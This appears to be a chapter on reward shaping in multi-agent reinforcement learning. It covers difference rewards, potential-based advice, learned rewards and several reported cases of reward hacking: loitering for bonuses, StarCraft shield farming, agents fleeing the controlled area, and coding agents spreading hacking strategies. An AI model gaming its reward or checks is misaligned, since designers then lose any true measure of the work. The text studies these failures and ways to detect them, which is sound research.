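An agent that raises its difference reward also raises the team's score. If only agent $i$ changes its action and the situation becomes $z'$, the subtracted score stays the same because agent $i$ plays no part in it. Therefore

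$$D_i(z') - D_i(z) = G(z') - G(z),$$

and the agent gains exactly as much as the team does.

### The beach problem

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on a crowding problem. A hundred agents choose among five sections of a beach, each with a capacity of 7. A section with $x$ visitors scores

$$L(x) = x e^{-x/7},$$

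which is highest at seven visitors, and the team's score is the sum over the five sections. An agent knows only which section it is on, and at each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring one.

A local reward gives each agent the score of its own section. The difference reward is $L(x) - L(x-1)$, because an agent does not affect the other four sections.

| Visitors on the section | Local reward for each visitor | Difference reward for each visitor |
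|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.55 | +0.10 |
| 7 | 2.58 | +0.03 |
| 8 | 2.55 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 1.15 | −0.11 |
| 72 | 0.002 | −0.0003 |

The seventh visitor to a section improves the team's score and the eighth lowers it. A local reward gives both about 2.6, so the eighth visitor has no reason to stay away. The team reward contains the right information, but to use it an agent would have to notice a change of 0.03 in a total that 99 other agents are also changing.

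With so many agents, the best arrangement puts seven on each of four sections and crowds the other 72 onto the fifth, for a team score of 10.30. Under local rewards, an agent in the crowd earns almost nothing and could earn 2.55 by joining a quieter section, so this arrangement would break up. The agents can instead settle into an even spread of 20 per section, which scores only 5.74. Under difference rewards, an agent's reward would fall from −0.0003 to −0.02 if it left the crowd, so it has a reason to stay. When Devlin and colleagues trained Q-learners on a single-move version, local rewards gave poor results, the team reward did significantly better and difference rewards did better still.

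### Credit for helping a partner

The argument that agent and team gain equally assumes that agent $i$ cannot affect the subtracted score. This holds when all agents act once, at the same time, but it can fail in longer tasks. Suppose a robot can either score 1 point itself or open a door, which lets its partner score 10 on the next step. By then the partner is already through the door, so removing the first robot changes nothing and its difference reward is 0. The robot therefore earns more by taking the 1 point, and the team scores 1 instead of 10. Replaying the whole episode without the robot could avoid this mistake, but it takes much more computation.

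Difference rewards can therefore change a game's equilibria. Devlin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the theorem that only potential-based advice is safe in every environment. Their own tasks don't expose the problem, because agents there cannot block or help each other's movements and each responds only to its own position. Nothing an agent does therefore affects what its partners would have scored without it.

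COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) uses a centralised critic to give each agent credit for its own contribution. It compares the value of the joint action with the average value over everything agent $i$ might have done instead, while holding its partners' actions fixed:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'; h_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big).$$

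The subtracted term is the counterfactual baseline. The critic can estimate it without extra simulation because it already assigns a value to every joint action. These values include future rewards, so an accurate critic would give the first robot credit for opening the door. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classes COMA as guidance that does not change the reward. The original game and its equilibria therefore stay the same, but an inaccurate critic can still mislead the agents about how to play that game.

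In the Climb Game, the counterfactual baseline doesn't help agents find the best outcome. Suppose both agents choose at random and agent 1 plays A. Its advantage is 17.33 if agent 2 also plays A, −24.33 if agent 2 plays B and −1.67 if agent 2 plays C. The average is −2.89, compared with 7.11 when agent 1 plays C, so training still moves agent 1 towards C. Because the baseline depends only on agent 2's action, it cannot change which of agent 1's actions has the highest average payoff. A difference reward has the same limitation, because the payoff it uses for agent 1's absence also depends only on agent 2's action.

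### Combining difference rewards with potentials

Devlin and colleagues proposed two ways to combine difference rewards with potential-based advice. CaP (counterfactual as potential) keeps the team reward and uses the team's score without agent $i$ as that agent's potential:

$$r_i = G(s') + \gamma G(s'_{-i}) - G(s_{-i}).$$

Designers do not need to write a potential for each new task, as long as the training program can calculate what the score would be without a given agent. The advice is potential-based, so it preserves the equilibria of the original game. In the door example, the first robot would still share in the team's 10 points.

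DRiP (difference rewards incorporating potential-based reward shaping) adds hand-written advice to the difference reward:

$$r_i = G(s') - G(s'_{-i}) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding potential-based shaping to difference rewards preserves the equilibria of the game that the difference rewards define, which may differ from those of the original game. *A Unified Framework* states that combining potentials and difference rewards leaves equilibria unchanged, but the 2014 proofs establish this only for CaP (Counterfactual as Potential).

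With 30 training runs per method, DRiP did best in every task. On the single-move beach, it converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. Devlin and colleagues counted a team as converged once ten episodes in a row came within 5% of its final average score. The test was far larger than earlier ones, which had applied potential-based advice to at most five agents learning together.

But much of the speed-up probably came from the potential, which assigned agents to sections by agent number. The first seven agents were assigned to the first section, the next seven to the second, the next 72 to the third, and so on. Each agent's potential was 10 on its assigned section and zero elsewhere. If every agent goes to its assigned section, the result is the best arrangement. As with anchoring in SAM, the designers had solved the coordination problem before training began, and they gave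 the baseline no such help.

Tests with three other potentials show that the quality of the advice mattered. One sent every agent to the middle section, one spread the agents evenly, and one favoured sections that were slightly overcrowded. The last made final performance worse with both the team reward and the difference reward. But difference rewards made the agents less dependent on good advice. Even with this bad advice, agents with difference rewards did as well in the end as agents with the team reward and its best advice, which was to send everyone to the middle.

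CaP produced smaller gains but needed no assignment. In the beach problem, when agents had one move, CaP outperformed the plain team reward but not the team reward with the numbered potential. When agents had five moves, the numbered potential helped much less, and CaP significantly outperformed both team rewards.

The other headline figure, joint policies up to 196% better than with difference rewards alone, comes from a different task. Four agents explored a 100-by-100 grid with four points of interest near the corners, one worth five times as much as the others. An agent could observe a point only from within ten squares, and only the best observation of each point counted. The agents started near the centre, so they earned nothing until one happened to come within range of a point. DRiP's potential was the distance from the centre, which rewarded them for moving outward.

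This baseline was weak, because difference rewards alone did worse than local rewards on the large grid. One likely reason is that an agent gets no difference reward when its partner already has a better view, whereas a local reward scheme rewards both. The shared landmark reward would cause a similar problem, because a robot that is not the closest to any landmark could step in the right direction and still receive a difference reward of zero. Devlin and colleagues note that difference rewards work best when the original reward changes gradually everywhere.

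They also tried combining CaP and DRiP, which typically did worse than difference rewards alone. Both use the same information about an agent's contribution, so the combination added noise without giving the agents anything new to learn from. They recommend CaP when the guarantee matters and DRiP when it does not.

### Learning a separate bonus for each agent

All these methods require either a hand-written potential or a way to calculate what the score would be without a given agent. LIIR (learning individual intrinsic reward; Du et al., 2019) instead learns the extra reward during training. It gives each agent a small network that computes a bonus from that agent's own observation and action, so agents that share one team reward can receive different bonuses for the same step.

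Training has two levels. First, agent $i$ improves its policy parameters $\theta_i$ using the environment reward plus its bonus, whose parameters are $\eta_i$:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i^{\text{shaped}}(\theta_i, \eta_i).$$

The program then asks how a slightly different bonus would have changed this update, and whether the team would have earned more as a result:

$$\eta_i' = \eta_i + \beta\, \nabla_{\theta_i'} J^{\text{env}}(\theta')\, \frac{\partial \theta_i'}{\partial \eta_i}.$$

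$J^{\text{env}}$ is the team's expected return from the environment reward alone. Suppose a bonus for turning left makes a robot turn left more often. If this raises $J^{\text{env}}$, the program increases the bonus, and if it lowers $J^{\text{env}}$, the program reduces the bonus.

This check measures the effect of only one policy update. When both agents choose at random in the Climb Game, the team's return rises fastest if agent 1 moves towards C, so the second level would learn a bonus for C and reinforce the poor outcome.

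A learned bonus of this kind does not have the potential form, so the shaped game may have equilibria that the original lacks. Measuring the team's return can reveal that a bonus is harmful, but it does not prove that the best policies are unchanged. *A Unified Framework* counted 21 methods, mostly for single agents, that revise an added reward during training. None both chooses the reward by measured performance and preserves the best policies exactly. A method could in principle do both by using measured performance to choose a potential.

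### ARMS and the ranking of trajectories

ARMS, the method of Abboud and Gal, replaces the environment reward entirely. The agents train on a learned reward for a while, and the program stores short segments of their behaviour. It then draws pairs of segments, checks which one earned more of the environment reward, and adjusts the learned reward to agree. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the learned reward added up over segment $\tau$, the model's probability that segment $\tau_1$ is better than $\tau_2$ is

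$$P(\tau_1 \text{ better}) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_2)}}.$$

Learned totals of 0.6 and 0.2 give a probability of about 60%. If the first segment really did earn more, training widens the gap. (The printed formulas would reward the worse segment, presumably because of a slip in notation.)

The aim is to turn a rare reward into a frequent one. In the grid experiments, a planner marked a route to each agent's destination, and an agent earned 0.01 for every step onto its route. Abboud and Gal withheld these points and released them every 20 steps. The segments were only 16 steps long, so about a fifth of them would have contained no release. Each agent earned points only for its own progress, so ARMS had to determine when an agent had done well but not which agent deserved the credit.

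By the end of training, 16 agents with decentralised critics reached a cumulative environment reward of 2,156 with ARMS, compared with 1,306 with the distance-based potential and 1,213 with no shaping. When the agents received their reward every 30 steps, the figures were 1,800, 905 and 763, respectively. ARMS had no advantage when they received it immediately.

But these agents had hardly learned the task. Abboud and Gal also measured throughput, the number of destinations that all agents together reach per time step. For the 16 agents trained with ARMS it was 0.002, or about one destination every two 256-step episodes. The agents had learned to step back and forth, earning a point every other step without making progress. They could do this because the environment reward gave a point for stepping onto the route but no penalty for stepping off it, much like the scheme that sent the bicycle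 round in circles. Steady progress would have earned a point at every step, but the agents kept repeating the same few movements, so the learned reward had no examples of better behaviour to learn from.

More random exploration helped break this cycle. After Abboud and Gal raised the exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35, the 16 agents reached about eight destinations per episode, and a team of 32 reached about 30 instead of fewer than three. Eight agents with a centralised critic barely improved. The results come from the policy with the median training reward in each setting, so they do not show how much throughput varies between training runs. The paper also did not report throughput for the other methods, so it is unclear whether agents using ARMS reached more destinations than agents using those methods.

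The collision results are more encouraging for safety. The table gives the average number of collisions per time step on 50 new maps, for agents with decentralised critics and the higher level of exploration.

| Agents | No shaping | Distance-based potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 2.88 | 2.96 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 7.77 | 6.62 | 4.27 |

The environment reward did not penalise collisions directly, but agents that block each other make less progress. The learned reward apparently reflected this, since in one example it turned negative when an agent passed next to another. ARMS agents also earned more reward on these maps, so they did not avoid collisions simply by standing still. A team of 32 still had more than four collisions at every step, which would be far too many for real robots.

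### What a ranking leaves out

Abboud and Gal prove that a learned reward can keep the original equilibria without having the potential form. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's best responses stay the same if the learned reward ranks every path open to it in the same order as the environment reward does. If this holds for every agent, whatever policies the others follow, the Nash equilibria also stay the same.

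The proof requires the two rankings to agree exactly and the environment to be deterministic. ARMS meets neither condition, because it learns from a limited sample of segments and the agents choose their actions at random with learned probabilities. In an example from Abboud and Gal, the learned reward totals 0.20 along the shorter of two routes and 0.22 along the longer one. Although the longer route earned more, they interpret the result as an incentive to take shorter routes, perhaps because an agent that arrives sooner can start on its next destination.

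A ranking shows which outcome is better but not by how much, so a reward learned from rankings can favour the wrong choice when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot can take a clear route worth 6 points or a short cut worth 10 if its partner stays out of the way and 0 if it does not, with equal probability. The clear route is better under the environment reward, since the short cut is worth only 5 on average. A learned reward of 2 for the clear route and 10 or 0 for the short cut puts the three outcomes in the same order, but the clear route is now worth less than the short cut's average of 5, so the robot would learn to take the short cut. This is a serious weakness if the bad outcome is a crash, because a comparison between two segments gets the same label whether the worse one contains a slight delay or a crash.

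The same freedom could also help a team. Raising the payoff for A with A in the Climb Game from 11 to 50 leaves the order of the payoffs unchanged. Under random play, the average payoff for A rises from −6.33 to 6.67, above the average for C, so both agents would move towards A. Accurate critics and correctly calculated potential-based advice cannot do this. But a payoff of 12 would fit the rankings that train the reward as well as 50 does, so designers could not count on getting the larger value.

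### Rewards that change during training

A learned reward changes during training, and only some changes preserve the original game. For potentials, *A Unified Framework* attributes this difference to whether the potential subtracted when an agent leaves a state cancels the potential added when it arrived.

Many designers fade advice out as the agents improve. The timing rule for changing potentials then applies to the weight as well, so the program has to remember the weight that applied on arrival:

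$$F_k = \gamma w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s).$$

If the program multiplies the whole advice by the current weight instead, a robot can gain reward from a visit, because the weight falls between arrival and departure and so the penalty for leaving is smaller than the reward for arriving. The error is small if the advice fades slowly. With a potential of 10, no discounting and a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over 10,000 steps, a one-step visit gains the robot only 0.001.

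Stored experience causes a similar problem for algorithms such as MADDPG, which learn repeatedly from past steps. Suppose a robot once moved from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 4, and the program has since doubled both values. Recalculating the advice for that step with both new values gives $8 - 4 = 4$, which is correct under the new potential. If the program updates only the value of the state the robot reached, it gets $8 - 2 = 6$ and gives the robot too much reward.

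| Change during training | Does the original game survive? |
|---|---|
| New potential, with each departure cancelling the earlier arrival | Yes |
| Fading weight, remembered from arrival to departure | Yes |
| Fading weight applied to the whole advice at each step | Not guaranteed, because loops can pay |
| Stored steps recalculated in full with the latest potential | Yes for any one potential, but the learner's target keeps moving |
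| Stored steps with only the arrival updated | Not guaranteed |
| Learned bonus outside the potential form, as in LIIR | Not guaranteed |
| Learned reward in place of the original, as in ARMS | Only with a separate proof |

Published guarantees for learned potentials can be wrong. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning arbitrary advice into a potential by learning a value function for it, and claimed that this preserved the best policies. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change which policies were best, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice to influence the choice of actions, giving it less weight as training proceeds.

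The same distinction applies to rewards written by language models. *A Unified Framework* describes Eureka, in which a language model writes reward code, the program trains agents with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Selecting code by measured performance can weed out rewards that plainly fail, but the code can still reward agents for going in circles. Designers can rule out this fault by having the model supply a potential, from which the training program calculates the shaping reward. *LLM-ALSO*, the foraging method that builds its potentials from named components, takes this approach with teams.

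## When the shaped reward departs from the designer's intent

A team can maximise its shaped reward and still behave in ways its designers did not want. A shaping gap arises when the shaping reward lets some other behaviour earn a higher total reward than the one the environment reward favours. A specification gap arises when the environment reward leaves out something the designers care about, such as keeping a load off an obstacle. An incentive gap arises when agents receive separate rewards and one agent can raise its own reward by lowering the team's.

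Potential-based advice preserves the environment reward's ranking of policies, so it keeps shaping from changing that ranking but doesn't correct faults in the environment reward itself. If that reward ranks a fast delivery that scrapes the obstacle above a slow, clean one, the advice preserves the mistake. If it rewards each robot separately and the resulting equilibria are bad for the team, the advice preserves those equilibria too.

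### A bonus worth more than the task

Suppose the designers of the landmark task pay every robot 8 points when the team has covered all three landmarks, which ends the episode. To help the robots find the landmarks, they also pay each robot 0.5 points for every step it spends near one. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that stays near a landmark for ever collects

$$0.5 + 0.5(0.95) + 0.5(0.95)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.95} = 10.$$

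Finishing earns a reward of only 8 and stops the bonus, so each robot earns more by loitering beside its landmark than by covering it. The episode cannot end until every landmark is covered, so one loitering robot holds up the whole team.

A time limit would not remove the incentive. If the robots loiter for $k$ steps and then finish, each earns

$$10(1 - 0.95^k) + 8(0.95^k) = 10 - 2(0.95^k),$$

which rises with $k$. In an episode of 25 steps, the robots would do best to finish on the last one, for a return of 9.42. Someone who checked only the success rate would see a team that completes every episode.

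The designers could reduce the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.95, the robots earn more reward by finishing at once as long as the bonus stays below 0.4 per step. If an engineer later raises the discount factor to 0.99, the limit falls to 0.08, and a bonus that used to be harmless can make the robots loiter.

A potential removes the incentive to loiter at any discount factor. Suppose each robot has a potential of 10 while it is near a landmark, and zero elsewhere and at the end of the episode. As in the earlier landmark example, it receives 9.5 for arriving. Each step it then stays there gives it $0.95 \times 10 - 10 = -0.5$, so the reward for loitering becomes a penalty of the same size. The table compares three plans for a robot that has already arrived, assuming its partners are ready to finish when it is.

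| Plan | Environment reward alone | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Loiter for 20 steps, then finish | 2.87 | 9.28 | −7.13 |
| Loiter for ever | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The bonus reverses the ranking of the plans. The potential lowers every plan's return by 10, so finishing at once still beats loitering forever by 8 points, as it did under the environment reward.

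### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, such as the one the designers want and the one they wrote. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

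$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

One reward is hackable with respect to another if a change of policy can raise the return under the first while lowering it under the second. The loitering bonus is hackable with respect to the environment reward, since switching from finishing to loitering raises the shaped return from 8 to 10 and lowers the environment return from 8 to 0.

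The main result is that almost every pair of rewards is hackable. A pair is unhackable over the set of all policies only if one of the rewards gives every policy the same return or the two rank all policies in the same order. A reward that merely leaves out some details therefore cannot be safe in this sense.

A short argument shows why. Suppose two rewards agree that policy A is best, worth 10, and that policy B is worst, worth 0. They disagree about policy C, which is worth 7 under the environment reward and 4 under the shaped reward. Now let the agent toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode and follow A 55% of the time and B otherwise. This mixture is worth 5.5 under both rewards. The environment reward ranks it below C and the shaped reward ranks it above C, so the pair is hackable. Whenever two rewards disagree about the relative worth of a policy like C, some mixture falls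 between the two values. (Policies that look only at the current state cannot remember a coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for them by a geometric argument.)

The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that nearly always choose the same action in each state, but it changes if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, and that either cleans a room or does not. If the designers reward it only for the attic and the bedroom, their reward and the true reward are not a hackable pair. But if they reward it only for the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms together.

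Even the better of these two rewards is hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both the full reward and the two-room reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 under the full reward but 0 under the two-room reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite order. The actors that MAPPO trains choose their actions with learned probabilities, so the stricter result applies to them.

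The theorem covers a single agent that sees the full state of a finite environment. It extends to a team one agent at a time, because a robot whose partners keep to fixed policies faces a single-agent problem. Potential-based advice passes the test, which requires a bonus to preserve the ranking of every policy and not only the best one. Suppose the designers cut the loitering bonus to 0.3, so that loitering for ever is worth 6 and finishing at once is still best. A policy that finishes at once in half of all episodes and otherwise wanders off is worth 4 with or without the bonus. Loitering therefore scores higher than this policy under the shaped reward, even though it never completes the task. A team that has not yet learned to finish reliably could therefore settle on loitering.

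Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts a pair of rewards as hackable when some policy does well by the true reward but badly by the written one, though training on the written reward is unlikely to find such a policy. Hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what engineers would notice. The written reward must correlate with the true one under some reference policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs when training on the written reward produces a policy that does worse than the reference by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this less strict definition and proves that its repaired reward cannot be hacked under it. A team that loitered for ever would count as hacking under both definitions if the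 reference policy sometimes finished the task.

### Failures that arise only in teams

Free riding comes from the gap between an agent's incentives and the team's. Suppose covering a landmark adds 3 points to the team's score, which the designers split equally among three robots, and the robot that covers it loses 1.2 points for the battery power it uses to get there. The team gains 1.8 points overall, but that robot receives 1 point and loses 1.2, so no robot moves. This is a Nash equilibrium. Potential-based advice might send the robots to the landmarks early in training, but each would still do better by staying put. If the designers instead credited every robot with the full 3 points, a robot would gain 1.8 by moving.

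Under a shared reward with no individual penalties for acting, a robot gains nothing by idling, but an idle robot still receives the reward its partners earn. An agent whose actions affect the score receives the correct update on average, though a noisy one, so *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) overstates the problem when it claims that a team reward provides no gradient for individual improvement. The paper also warns that a reward that produces cooperation at one point in training may produce defection later, as the agents' partners change.

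A bonus that seems sensible for one robot can lead a team to duplicate effort. If each robot receives 0.5 points per step near any landmark, three robots beside the same landmark receive as much as three that have spread out, so they have no reason to look for other landmarks. A potential function that counts covered landmarks gives no extra reward when a second robot arrives at the same one.

A team can also exploit a bonus that no agent could collect alone. Suppose two robots must carry a package to a goal, and the designers give each of them 1 point whenever one hands it to the other. If the robots pass it back and forth at every step, each collects $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, compared with 8 for delivering it. Testing each robot separately would not reveal the problem, because a lone robot has nobody to pass to. Neither robot would gain by breaking off to make the delivery, so the exploit is an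 equilibrium. A potential based on the package's location would remove the exploit, because a robot would lose what it earned by handing the package over when the package came back.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unintended alliance of this kind. In a training method called PAIRED, one program designs tasks for two learners and is rewarded with the difference between their scores. The stronger learner's score is meant to show what is achievable, so the designer program should produce tasks that are possible but too hard for the weaker learner. In a test on simulated robots, the designer program applied forces to the robots' joints, and it appeared to tell the learners apart and push the weaker one harder. The designer program and the stronger learner both gained from a wider difference, whether or not the tasks taught the weaker learner anything. The researchers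 did not establish how the program distinguished the two, so collusion by the stronger learner is only a possible explanation.

### Two exploits from the StarCraft benchmark

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge shows both a shaping gap and a specification gap. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) states that the goal is to win as many battles as possible. It offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but recommends a default shaped reward for damage dealt, enemies killed and victory. The default gives 10 points per kill and 200 for killing every enemy, according to *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025).

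Some enemy units have shields that absorb damage and then recover. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to exploit this by letting a unit's shields recover when they could have killed it, then attacking again. If a unit has 50 shield points, agents can earn another 50 points of reward after each full recovery, while killing the unit earns them 10 points once. Four recoveries would match the bonus for winning the battle.

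The exploit also requires the whole team to hold fire. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shields regenerate only after a unit has been out of combat for some time, so one agent that kept firing would prevent the exploit from working. As in the bicycle case, the underlying fault is that agents were rewarded for progress but not penalised when it was undone. A potential equal to minus the enemies' remaining health and shields would have penalised the agents for every point that regenerated.

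The other exploit occurred without any shaping. Jakob Foerster recalled that in early experiments the rewards were rising and the agents seemed to be learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at winning, then took over the units. The reward measured victories accurately, but nothing in the reward or the simulator required the trained agents to do the winning, as the designers had intended. The designers fixed the problem by changing what happens at the boundary.

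Potential-based advice would have prevented the shield exploit but not the escape. Evaluating the team on the sparse reward would not have exposed the escape either, because the agents had won.

Hide-and-seek agents trained by Baker and colleagues exploited a similar omission. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight. In an early version with no outer boundary, they picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. Later, hiders learned to push ramps through the boundary wall so that seekers could not use them, and seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. Both behaviours relied on quirks of the physics simulator.

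These accounts show that such failures occur in real training, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 cases because the behaviour was surprising. For StarCraft, they report the researchers' recollections but no win rates or number of affected runs.

### Stronger learners and sudden changes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic measurements of how reward hacking grows with capability. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some rewards gave too little weight to one of the designer's aims, some measured an aim by the wrong quantity, and one measured an aim over too small an area. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger networks eventually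 scored worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the decline was abrupt.

In one traffic task, a trained policy controls some of the cars joining a motorway, while the others follow a model of human driving. The designers want short journeys, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. If 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second while one car waits, the average speed is 28.6. If letting that car in slows everyone to 27, the average falls to 27, so blocking the car earns a higher reward even though its passengers never arrive.

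A small network may behave well only because it has not found a way to exploit the reward, so early results can be misleading. The flawed rewards were also not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues checked the correlation between flawed and true rewards in four settings, and it was negative only in the merging example.

They also tested whether software could spot a reward-hacking policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where 50% is no better than guessing, and each task had only 10 to 23 policies to classify. A team trained with a centralised critic might find exploits sooner if the critic predicts the shaped reward more accurately, but these experiments cannot show whether it would, because they always enlarged the actor and critic networks together and used one policy to control all the automated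 cars.

More recent evidence suggests that better algorithms have not removed the problem. In 2026, the ARMS agents exploited an environment reward by stepping back and forth for route points, and their learned shaping reward reinforced the habit. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that every added shaping component gives a policy something new to exploit. It also cites work in which language models that learned to exploit their rewards later misbehaved more seriously, including by committing sabotage. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that a reward-hacking strategy can spread from one coding agent to others.

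### A high score with few landmarks covered

In the landmark-coverage experiment in Aditya Akella's *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, MAPPO scored higher than IPPO but covered fewer landmarks. This may be an example of a shaped score that hides poor performance. Each training run lasted 5,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. Akella also tested DMARL-RSA, in which each independent agent learned its own shaping reward.

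| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 | 0.888 |

Akella calls the mismatch a coordination paradox and interprets it as a sign of sophisticated teamwork. On this account, the MAPPO agents took complementary positions that kept the total distance to the landmarks low, while the independent agents each rushed to the nearest landmark and got in each other's way.

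In principle, a team can have a lower total distance to the landmarks while covering fewer of them. A team that stays 0.3 units from each of the three landmarks has a total distance of 0.9 and covers none, while a team that covers one landmark exactly and stays 1 unit from the other two has a total of 2. But this cannot explain MAPPO's positive score, because the environment reward consists only of penalties. The score presumably includes the shaping reward, which added 0.5 points per covered landmark and a bonus for being close to one. Akella does not say which reward the published scores measure.

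The returns early in training support this reading. Across seeds, MAPPO's starting returns ranged from about −20 to +19, but a reward with a maximum of zero cannot produce a return of +19. The 39-point range is also wider than the final difference between the methods. Since the final scores varied little between seeds, the run that started near +19 must have lost about 17 points during training, which is hard to explain if the team was discovering a sophisticated strategy.

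The bonuses explain the positive sign more easily than the size of the difference. According to the paper, IPPO received the same shaping, and it covered more landmarks. If the coverage figures are averages per step, the coverage bonus over 25 steps is $0.5 \times 0.273 \times 25 = 3.4$ points for MAPPO and $0.5 \times 0.960 \times 25 = 12$ for IPPO. If both scores include the bonuses, MAPPO would have had to gain about 34 points on IPPO from the proximity bonus, shorter distances or fewer collisions. A large proximity bonus could do this if the MAPPO agents had learned to stay near landmarks without covering them, as in the example with the 8-point finishing reward. Or the program may have included bonuses only in MAPPO's score. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

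Other details make the comparison less reliable. MAPPO used a higher learning rate and more updates per batch than the other methods, although Akella describes the core settings as consistent. Akella also says that all three methods received the hand-written bonuses, but lists only the learned reward for DMARL-RSA. As printed, the environment reward adds up each agent's distance to its nearest landmark, so three agents at one landmark would incur no distance penalty. The standard task measures from each landmark to its nearest agent, and Akella used the standard simulator, so the error may be only in the printed formula. The reported effect size puts MAPPO and DMARL-RSA 2.84 standard deviations apart, but the reported means and standard deviations imply about 42.

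The evidence better supports the rival reading, at least for MAPPO's score. MAPPO had the lowest landmark coverage, which is the only published result that the bonuses could not inflate directly. None of the three methods learned the task well, since even IPPO covered fewer than one landmark on average. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that teams need centralised training, but it clearly shows why researchers should report the environment reward separately.

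### Checks that expose the difference

The most useful check is to evaluate trained agents without the shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that in classical shaping, agents are still evaluated on the original objective. For the landmark task, this means reporting the environment reward without the shaping term, along with separate figures for distances, collisions, landmarks covered and time taken. The time taken would show whether robots loiter until the last step.

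Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, build this check into the choice of reward. A language model writes candidate shaping rewards for Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. The program trains a MAPPO team on each candidate, then ranks the candidates only by the unshaped reward of 20 points per delivery. A candidate that led agents to hoard ingredients would score badly however large its bonuses were. Over two rounds of four candidates, the best one raised the unshaped return from 32 to 103 in a kitchen where agents had to pass items to each other, and from 13 to 153 in one with a circular corridor. (The paper lists 0.15 deliveries per episode for the lower of those last two figures. At 20 points each, 13 points would be 0.65 deliveries, which also fits the twelvefold improvement that the text claims.)

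These gains may be somewhat inflated. The winner was the best of up to eight candidate rewards, each tested in a single training run, so it could have beaten a better reward by luck. Retraining with the winning reward and new seeds would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

Urgun and Gungor also examine how the shaping reward treats the two agents. If the agents collect total bonuses $S_1$ and $S_2$, the payoff imbalance is approximately

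$$\Delta = \frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}.$$

Bonuses of 9 and 3 give an imbalance of 0.5. A high imbalance can indicate that the shaping guides one agent and neglects the other, as might happen when one agent has to pass ingredients to a partner who cooks. A second measure, incentive alignment, is the correlation between the agents' bonuses from step to step. Neither measure would reveal a problem if two robots passed a package back and forth, because they would receive equal bonuses at the same moments. The imbalance would be zero, and the alignment would be perfect if the bonuses varied enough to calculate it. These measures can help explain a poor unshaped score but cannot replace it.

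To detect free riding, engineers can replace one agent with a stationary one and measure how far the team's score falls. If the score does not fall, that agent added nothing to it in the situations tested, though the agent might still be useful as a spare. Repeating the test for each agent, and for pairs, helps to distinguish idle agents from those that duplicate each other's work. If two robots cover the same landmark, replacing either one would not lower the score, but replacing both would.

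Designers can find some exploits before training by looking for events that agents can repeat. For each event, they can calculate what an endless loop would earn and compare it with the reward for finishing. In the loitering example, this takes one division. For a team, designers also have to look for loops that need several agents, such as passing a package back and forth or letting an enemy recover so they can attack it again.

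Engineers also have to keep evaluating agents on the unshaped reward throughout training, and repeat the evaluation whenever they enlarge the network or train for longer. In the Atari task, Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards rose together at first, but further training then lowered the true reward, so an early check would have found no problem.

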